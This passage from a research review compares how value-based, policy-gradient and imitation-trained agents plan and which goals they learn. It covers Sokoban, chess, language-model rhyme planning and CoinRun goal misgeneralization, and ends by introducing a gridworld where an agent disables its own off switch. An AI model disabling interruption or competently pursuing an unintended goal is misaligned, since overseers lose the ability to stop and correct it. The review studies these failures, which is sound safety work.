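*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that Leela trains in the same way as AlphaZero. The policy-only player in both engines therefore imitates a search. The value-only player, which looks one move ahead, was stronger by 215 points in AlphaZero and 126 in Leela. Part of that advantage comes from extra computation, since the value player evaluates about 30 positions per turn and the policy player evaluates one. Full search, with 400 simulations per move, added another 478 points in AlphaZero and 440 in Leela.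 Planning before each move thus made a bigger difference than the choice between the two networks, even though researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network.

### What supervised training leaves out

All three predictors in the main comparison learned by supervised training from Stockfish, an engine that searches. None of them received a reward, explored, or learned from its own games. The action-value network chooses moves like a value-based agent, but it learned its values by imitating Stockfish's evaluations. The study therefore compares kinds of training label rather than Q-learning with behavioral cloning.

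Training on Stockfish's labels probably makes value prediction look easier than it is. The labels were fixed and mostly accurate, whereas a Q-learner's targets depend partly on its own estimates. The labels also measure how good a move is when strong play follows it, and the network may not play that well.

The study measures skill, so it doesn't show which player would keep pursuing the same goal if the rules changed. Even shuffling the back-row pieces at the start, as Fischer random chess does, lowered the 9-million-parameter action-value player's rating against bots from 2054 to 1539. Ruoss and colleagues did not report a comparable test of the clone.

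Miłosz and colleagues took the network that had imitated Leela's search and trained it further by policy gradient on games against itself, without search. After 2,000 steps, the highest-rated version had gained 16.6 rating points, with a margin of error of 8.3. They chose it from many versions, so this small gain is probably somewhat inflated. Longer training might achieve more.

### How a clone's errors build up

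The old worry that a clone's losses grow with the square of a task's length, because one mistake leads to others, goes back to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose a task has *H* steps and pays one point for every step on which the clone is still on course. At each step the clone makes an error with probability ε, and after an error it never recovers. An early error costs nearly all the points and a late one costs few, so for small ε the expected loss is about

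$$\epsilon\,(1 + 2 + \dots + H) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon H^2$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, the clone loses about 4.9 points in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. If it could recover from each error after losing one point, it would lose only 0.1 points in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one. The best-known remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

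The argument treats the error rate as fixed, but longer demonstrations also contain more training data. If doubling the length halves the error rate per step, the total loss only doubles. This intuition underlies the linear bound that Foster and colleagues proved for deterministic experts. When they lengthened the task in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow as a share of the possible reward. They also proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts randomly, and that asking the expert for help doesn't generally improve on cloning without further assumptions.

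These results apply to chess moves and words, which come from a fixed list. Imitation can do worse when actions are continuous, like the forces and angles a robot chooses. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system naturally settles down after a disturbance. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and recordings from which the learner can't tell which system it faces. Each expert's corrections would destabilize the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but a learner that did nothing would not be imitating the expert. In the paper's simulation, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy.

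The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, simple policy, including offline reinforcement learning, so learning values doesn't remove the problem. Committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) can help, as can policies with more complex randomness or demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the first and last of these remedies.

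### When recorded rewards help

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded situations, actions and rewards, without letting it act. Its main difficulty is that the agent's value estimates can be wrong for actions the recordings don't cover. Another of the chess tests shows this. Ruoss and colleagues let their networks choose from all 1,968 moves in the notation, most of them illegal in any given position. The clone picked a legal move in 99.5% of ordinary test positions, and the action-value network in only 0.5%, which is worse than choosing at random. Training had never adjusted the action-value network's scores for illegal moves, so the highest-scoring move was usually an illegal one whose score happened to be high. Chess programs avoid this with a list of legal moves, but a robot has no list of the actions whose values it has learned properly. Conservative methods therefore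 lower the value estimates of actions that are rare or missing in the recordings.

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) worked out when offline reinforcement learning beats cloning, assuming that the recorded rewards are correct. If an expert made all the recordings and the task has no special structure, neither method has an advantage. Offline reinforcement learning can do better if only a few moments are critical. For example, a robot can cross a wide hall by many paths but has to be precise at a narrow doorway. An agent can learn from rewards that many actions in the hall are good enough, while a clone tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices even there. Learning from rewards can also do better if the starting positions change.

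The advantage is greatest when the recordings include mistakes. In a simulated task where a robot had to move an obstacle, open a drawer and grasp an object, a policy cloned from an expert succeeded 14.5% of the time. A conservative Q-learner trained on the same recordings succeeded 12.3% of the time without tuning and 23.5% with it. When trained on an equal number of recordings from a noisy expert, including failures, it reached 85.7%. The Q-learner could learn from the failures what happens away from the expert's path, but a clone can't use them this way because nothing in its training marks them as failures.

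The results on expert recordings were more mixed. With a simulated hand, the tuned Q-learner averaged higher than the clone at using a hammer (78.1% against 71.0%) but lower at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%). Without tuning, it scored lower than the clone on both tasks.

More recent robotics work fits this pattern. *ROVE* (2026) describes the growing use of value models for data that mixes successful recoveries, clumsy human control and failed attempts. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that offline reinforcement learning is less suited to robotics datasets when people can easily collect successful demonstrations.

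### Joining parts of different recordings

An agent that learns values can also combine pieces of recordings into a route that nobody demonstrated, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one recording goes from A to a crossroads B and then to a dead end, and another goes from C to B and then to a reward of 10. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning gives the rewarding turn at B a value of 10 and the step from A to B a value of 9. An agent that starts at A will therefore go through B to the reward, although neither recording contains that whole route.

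A clone that samples its actions takes each turn at B half the time, so it averages 4.5 from A. Training it only on the successful recording would teach it the right turn at B but leave it with no example of what to do at A.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) describes stitching as characteristic of temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The paper adds stitching to a supervised method by estimating how likely the agent is to reach its goal and maximizing that estimate. Stitching therefore doesn't require Q-learning's step-by-step updates, though this method still relies on a kind of value estimate.

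### Matching the result without copying the path

Imitation learning can use value functions even without recorded rewards. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OVI, an algorithm that tries to match the expert's return without reproducing all its actions. The learner acts, and the expert indicates what it would have done in the situations the learner reaches. OVI then looks for the value function that rates the expert's choices furthest above the learner's, and shifts the learner toward actions that this function rates highly. It repeats this with new value functions to shrink the largest gap between expert and learner under any of them.

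This can be easier than copying, because an expert may choose arbitrarily among equally good actions and a clone has to learn those choices. Viano and colleagues tested the idea on four standard control tasks, with an expert network 64 units wide and learners from 2 to 64 units wide. Cloning and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI performed well even at the smallest width. In a separate artificial task, OVI's return approached the expert's while its paths stayed as different from the expert's as at the start.

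OVI needs to be able to ask the expert, because a learner that matches only the return may take a route the expert never took and reach situations that no recording covers. Viano and colleagues proved that with fixed recordings, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow with the number of states, even if the learner knows that the expert's value function is one of just two candidates. Cloning can succeed with far fewer demonstrations if the expert's policy belongs to a small enough set of candidates.

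## Whether policies without a built-in planner learn to plan

The recurrent network that learned to switch levers might have been reasoning about swaps or only counting failures, and researchers could not tell which from its ordinary behavior. They can learn more by examining a network's internals. If networks trained without a built-in planner plan anyway, labels like "model-free" and "imitator" do not reliably predict consequentialist behavior.

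### Reading a plan and testing whether it matters

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers look for a plan in them by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the network's later actions from its earlier activations. A linear probe has one vector *w* for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score *w* · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations. The probe has to predict better than a control, such as a probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. Otherwise it may be computing the answer itself rather than detecting a plan the network computed.

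Even an accurate probe shows only that a model contains information about its future outputs. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although the task needs no planning.

A stronger test changes the activations and checks whether the behavior changes to match. Adding *w* to *h* raises the probe's score for that answer by the squared length of *w*, so adding a large enough multiple of *w* changes the probe's output to a different plan. If the network was using the plan, its behavior should now follow the new one. Another method, activation patching, replaces some activations with those the network produced for a different input.

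### Agents that learned to plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network called DRC that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. DRC has no built-in search procedure or model of the game, but it has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

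Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet they did far better than probes given the raw board. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

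To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

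Those levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they excluded pushes that would obviously ruin the puzzle and counted success in any one of the alternative directions. Their probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. A probe for the agent's own steps also predicted fairly well, but changing the corresponding activations had the intended effect only 7.1% of the time, so the plan seems to consist mostly of box moves.

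The agent also revises its plans. Bush and colleagues show it abandoning a blocked route for a longer one and changing which box goes to which target. It also planned in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, the kind of change that led the Q-learner at the junction to make two wasted trips. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the plan they decoded matched its later actions more closely.

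Sometimes the agent creates this thinking time itself. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it often walks in a circle near the start of a level, even though every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Its plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles, which suggests that most of them give it time to think.

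The evidence on how the agent chooses between plans is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value attached to each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans and pick the best. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism through the network's weights. The network extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles send a negative signal back along a route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route take over. When two routes conflict at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold these routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

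This is a crude form of evaluation, because the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length, even though the training reward penalizes every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network extends each route only a few squares at a time, so a short one connects to its target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

They regard the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, meaning trained networks that pursue a goal through their own internal reasoning. That seems fair if the goal is getting boxes onto targets in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a separate agent trained on a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

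### Look-ahead in a network that copies a search

Leela's policy network could in principle imitate Leela's search just by recognizing patterns on the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network also looks ahead to future moves, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not.

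In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. The network processes each square separately enough to test this. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered the strong network's move but had little effect on the weak one's. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing the activations of one square at a time with those from the altered board.

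In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of the player's second move (h4 in this puzzle) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55, which would lower it only to 37%. A probe predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

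They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

This is good evidence that the network uses look-ahead in hard positions. But Jenner and colleagues looked only at puzzles with one best line and did not test whether the network compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves.

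A network can find the correct move and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism worked much as it did in solved puzzles, but later layers replaced the winning move, usually a sacrifice, with a safer one. Reducing the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats restored the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

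On these positions, the search that generates Leela's training data put 93.1% of the weight on the correct move, so a bad training target did not cause these failures. The network's value output also favored the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. Two outputs of one network can therefore favor different moves even when they share nearly all their layers, and a learned planner doesn't guarantee a coherent policy.

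### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, reasoning in writing before it moved. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

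When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. It also collected the key in 17% of runs with no door to unlock. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The model pursued the goal it was given but could be distracted by useless keys, which Arghal and colleagues suspect it associates with progress in games.

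They then trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. A small neural network identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly and located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average. On grids where the neural network reached 76% accuracy, a linear probe reached only 39%. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map, so some of the errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal pursuit. Some of these moves must fit the decoded map by chance, though, because about half of all possible moves in an open grid bring the agent closer to the goal.

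Evidence for a plan was weaker. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time after it finished. The best probe predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of runs. Random guessing among four directions would succeed about 0.1% of the time. A stricter baseline, which uses only the information that the goal is somewhere down and to the right, is to guess randomly between those two directions. This would succeed about 3% of the time.

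The interventions were inconclusive. Patching changed the model's moves only when Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The decoded information is therefore best treated as a forecast of the next few moves, and there is no evidence that the model evaluates or revises it internally. The model may do much of its planning in its written reasoning, where these probes would not detect it.

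### Planning a rhyme

Poetry gives a cleaner test of planning inside a language model. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes how representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, as they should if the model chose the rhyme first.

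Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same ability in 23 open-weight models, many of them only pretrained. Adding a vector at the end of the first line could change both the rhyme and the words before it. In another test, the models had to supply the final word of lines they had written, without seeing the first line of the couplet. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words were leading toward it. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at about a billion parameters.

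Other results are less favorable. Maar and colleagues could add their vector at the last word of the first line, which may simply change the sound the model has to match. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the last word and the line break separately. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. Patching the line break switched Gemma's rhyme up to 63% of the time but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept referring back to the rhyming word.

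Hanna and Ameisen found mixed evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model correctly wrote "an" because it already represented "accountant" as an upcoming word, and suppressing that representation made "an" less likely. In couplets, they could change the rhyme the model was preparing to write, but the words it wrote next did not lead up to the new rhyme. They think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, depending on how much planning reduces the training error.

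These experiments also suggest why reinforcement learning might encourage more planning than pretraining. During pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still gets the "an" from the human text before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own output, so it has to continue from its mistakes. None of the experiments compares the two kinds of training directly, and the models tested are much weaker than today's best.

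### What learned planning means for the three views

The Sokoban results support the view that training pressure can matter more than architecture, since model-free training produced an agent that plans and revises its plans. Leela's network extends this to imitation, but it was trained to imitate a search algorithm, and imitating human writing may create less pressure to look ahead. None of these systems is a Q-learner, so the results don't show whether learning values makes planning more or less likely.

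For Byrnes and Turner, search is still the main concern, but developers can't rule it out by checking how they trained a model. They would have to examine the network's internals, and a probe alone could mislead them. The overridden chess moves and the useless keys fit better with the view that large networks are not coherent optimizers, because they show that a network that plans can still fail to act on its plan or get distracted.

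Planning within a task also falls well short of pursuing one goal across many tasks. The Sokoban agent finds new routes when its circumstances change, but every route ends at a target because its training rewarded nothing else. To learn what goal such an agent pursues, researchers have to separate the intended goal from other things that correlated with reward in training.

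## Which goal an agent learns when several fit its training

Suppose the junction always has a red door on the right, with the reward of 10 behind it. An agent that has learned to turn right and an agent that has learned to go through the red door will behave identically throughout training. They will behave differently only if someone moves the door and the reward to the left. More training at the old junction can't determine which goal an agent has, because both goals already earn the full reward.

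*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training method that guarantees only good performance in training may produce a highly capable agent with the wrong goal. This can happen when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but lead to very different behavior elsewhere. The proof does not establish how often it happens, which depends on the goal the network learns more easily.

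An agent in a new situation can become incompetent, for example by walking into walls. It can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this second failure may be more dangerous, because the agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended.

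### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, always placing the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

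An agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, which suggests that the coin still influenced it slightly. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. One reader of an early version of the results put the reduction at about two thirds. Placing the coin randomly in more levels reduced the misses further.

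Agents learned different wrong goals in other tasks. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. It still relied on location even when the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region around the corner. Another agent learned to find a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training made color a better guide than shape.

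In a third maze, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already had. GPT-OSS-20B also picked up useless keys in its grid world, but for the maze agent we know what the training rewarded.

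### The actor and the critic learned different goals

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the PPO agent's actor and critic had each learned in CoinRun. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also traced which parts of the image most affected the estimates, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

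They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stayed there or come back after passing through. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic valued being at the wall.

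An engineer could turn the critic into a value-based agent by ignoring the actor and always choosing the move that leads to the state with the critic's highest estimate. The state-value chess program from Ruoss and colleagues chooses its moves this way. In CoinRun, such an agent should run to the wall and stay near it, while the trained actor, a policy-gradient agent, runs past. Both agents would come from the same reward, levels and experience, and the actor and critic even share most of their network. The rule for choosing actions can therefore change which goal a system pursues, as well as how reliably it pursues it.

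Acting on the critic's estimates would have removed the disagreement between actor and critic, because an agent that always picks the action it estimates to be best can't act against its estimates. It would not have fixed the problem, since neither goal was the coin, but the estimates would have been a better guide to the agent's behavior. In an actor-critic system the critic's estimates can mislead, and Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

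The experiment only partly substitutes for training a value-based agent, because the critic learned from the actor's experience, which never included anything beyond the wall. A Q-learner would have explored differently and might have learned something else.

### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

We could describe almost any failure as success at some other goal, which is Shah's objection to coherence arguments again. Langosco and colleagues therefore ask which of two explanations makes an agent's path τ more probable. It may be an "agent" heading for some goal *R*, or a "device" with a fixed set of reactions *d* to what is in front of it:

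$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights η give the probability of each goal or set of reactions before anyone sees the path. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward but the agent explanation fits its paths better on average than the explanation based on reactions.

Langosco and colleagues checked this test on artificial paths in a small grid, where the goal could be any open square. Paths that always led to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as paths that reached the real goal. Paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. The test uses only behavior, so it could also classify Q-learners and clones. But its results depend on the weights, which are hard to choose well, and the sums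 quickly become too large to compute in complex environments. Langosco and colleagues did not apply it to the CoinRun agent.

### What a clone learns from its demonstrator

An imitation-trained policy has to learn from recordings what its demonstrator was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. It then predicts the recordings well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking.

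Repeating the previous action can look just as good. If a driver brakes once for 20 steps in a recording of 200, a network that copies the last action is wrong only on the two steps where the braking starts and stops. It matches the driver on 99% of the steps but would never start braking on its own.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. Clones that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as clones that didn't, or never caught up. In Pong, the clone that saw it predicted new recordings better but played worse. They found the same pattern in earlier results on simulated driving. A policy that could see the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator better than one that couldn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

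A car that never brakes mostly lacks competence, but recordings can also leave the goal ambiguous. Suppose we record an expert player who goes for the coin wherever it is, but only on levels where the coin is at the far right. "Go right" and "go to the coin" then predict the recordings equally well, so a clone could learn to run past coins that the expert would have collected.

De Haan and colleagues propose training a single network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They find the right subset by asking the expert about situations where the candidate policies disagree, or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards. In the second method, the reward only selects among interpretations of the recordings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the problem as unsolved, because nobody has shown that a fix for one case transfers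 to another. Its examples include robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

Language models can misgeneralize without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues give an example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), using DeepMind's language model Gopher. Its prompt contained examples in which the computer asked for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When the expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked questions such as "What's 6?". Shah and colleagues conclude in *more examples of goal misgeneralization* that the problem can occur with any learning system. However, Gopher's redundant questions could equally be a habit, and they are weaker evidence of a goal than the behavior of an agent that finds its way through new mazes to the wrong corner.

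### A network with more than one goal

An agent may also learn several of the goals that fit its training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. Mini and colleagues then placed the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

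Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. That is better than always guessing "cheese", so the choice depended partly on the layout. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps to get there. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would ignore straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens responses to particular situations.

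Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's position. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also track it.

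In another test, they recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to. A similar edit could make the agent more drawn to the corner, but not less. These results suggest that the network represents cheese and the corner at least partly separately, instead of scoring every outcome on a single scale.

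### Better planning toward the wrong goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that predicts how much reward each situation will bring. Suppose the CoinRun agent worked like this and its reward model had learned to predict high reward for reaching the wall. With a poor model of the game's physics, the agent might reach the wall half the time and sometimes stumble into the coin, while with a better one it would nearly always reach the wall. Improving its model of the world would make it more competent but could also make its goal misgeneralization worse.

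This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the risk it describes is specific to planners and fits part of Byrnes's concern about search.

### Training on the levels that separate the goals

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests looking for situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, automate this search using regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible return. For a policy π on a level θ, it is

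$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels place the cheese away from the corner, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could settle on such an agent. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is how far its return falls short of the best possible return on that level. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, so the regret from ignoring the cheese could be nearly 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within 0.01 of the best score on this objective would also be within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

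They tested the idea with PPO in three grid games. Ordinary training worked only when at least about 10% of levels separated the goals in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most flexible adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible return on each, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did.

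Real training would have to estimate the best possible return, which proved difficult in the keys-and-chests game. Agents seldom achieved a high return by chance on levels with many keys, so the estimates understated their regret there. With these estimates, the flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a correct reward on the unusual levels and some way to find or create them. Within those limits, the results support the view that training pressure matters more than the type of agent, because changing the training levels changed the goal the agent learned while the learning algorithm stayed the same.

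### Goals left over from earlier training

The order of training can also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 PPO agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most learned to find one object and then another. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs, many with colors or shapes it had never pursued.

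In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, excluding near-ties, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even though their training never involved choosing between two goals. Shape usually influenced these agents more than color did, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so neither feature is always the stronger influence.

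Values from the first stage persisted after the second and affected what the agent learned next. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum only as far as needed. In a simplified version, an agent pursues an object reliably once its features' values add up to 1, and training divides any shortfall equally between the features. An agent trained to find a red plus would value red and plus at 0.5 each. If it then learned to find a red cross, the total would start at 0.5, so training would raise red to 0.75 and cross to only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for cross in an agent trained on the red cross alone.

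Brown and Young fitted their full model only to agents with one training stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages well. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

### Comparing learners on the same task

Langosco and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Brown and Young all used PPO, so their studies can't show whether a Q-learner or a behavior-cloned policy would have learned a different goal if trained on the same situations. Brown and Young name deep Q-networks as important future work.

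In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) trained a PPO agent and a behavioral clone with the same policy architecture on the same task, finding their way through simulated buildings. The clone learned from shortest paths and succeeded about 96% of the time on routes it had seen. On new routes in the same buildings, the PPO agent succeeded 96.75% of the time, more often than the clone. Doubling the clone's demonstrations nearly closed the gap on a measure that rewards short paths, but the clone still reached its destination less often. However, Song told both agents where to go throughout each trip, so the comparison measures how well they reach a given goal, not which goal they learned.

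*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) compares cloning, offline reinforcement learning and a method with a learned world model on several games, including CoinRun. It reports only average returns, so readers can't tell whether an agent that missed the coin died on the way or ran past it.

To compare the methods directly, researchers could train a PPO agent and a Q-network on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, and a clone on recordings of a coin-seeking expert playing the same levels. They could then move the coin and have each agent always take its highest-scoring action. Making the end wall permeable would also show whether the Q-network stops there, as the PPO critic's estimates suggest it might, or keeps running like the PPO actor.

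## Why some value learners leave the off switch alone

In the best-known test of whether agents learn to disable their own off switch, a policy-gradient agent disabled it and a Q-learner, a value-based agent, left it alone. The Q-learner did so even though an agent that can earn reward only while it is free to act seems to have an obvious reason to disable the switch.

### The warehouse

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid that represents a warehouse. Every step costs the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 50 and ends the episode. The short route crosses a square where a supervisor stops the agent in half of all episodes. A stopped agent stays there until the episode ends at step 100. The long route passes over a button that disables the interruption.

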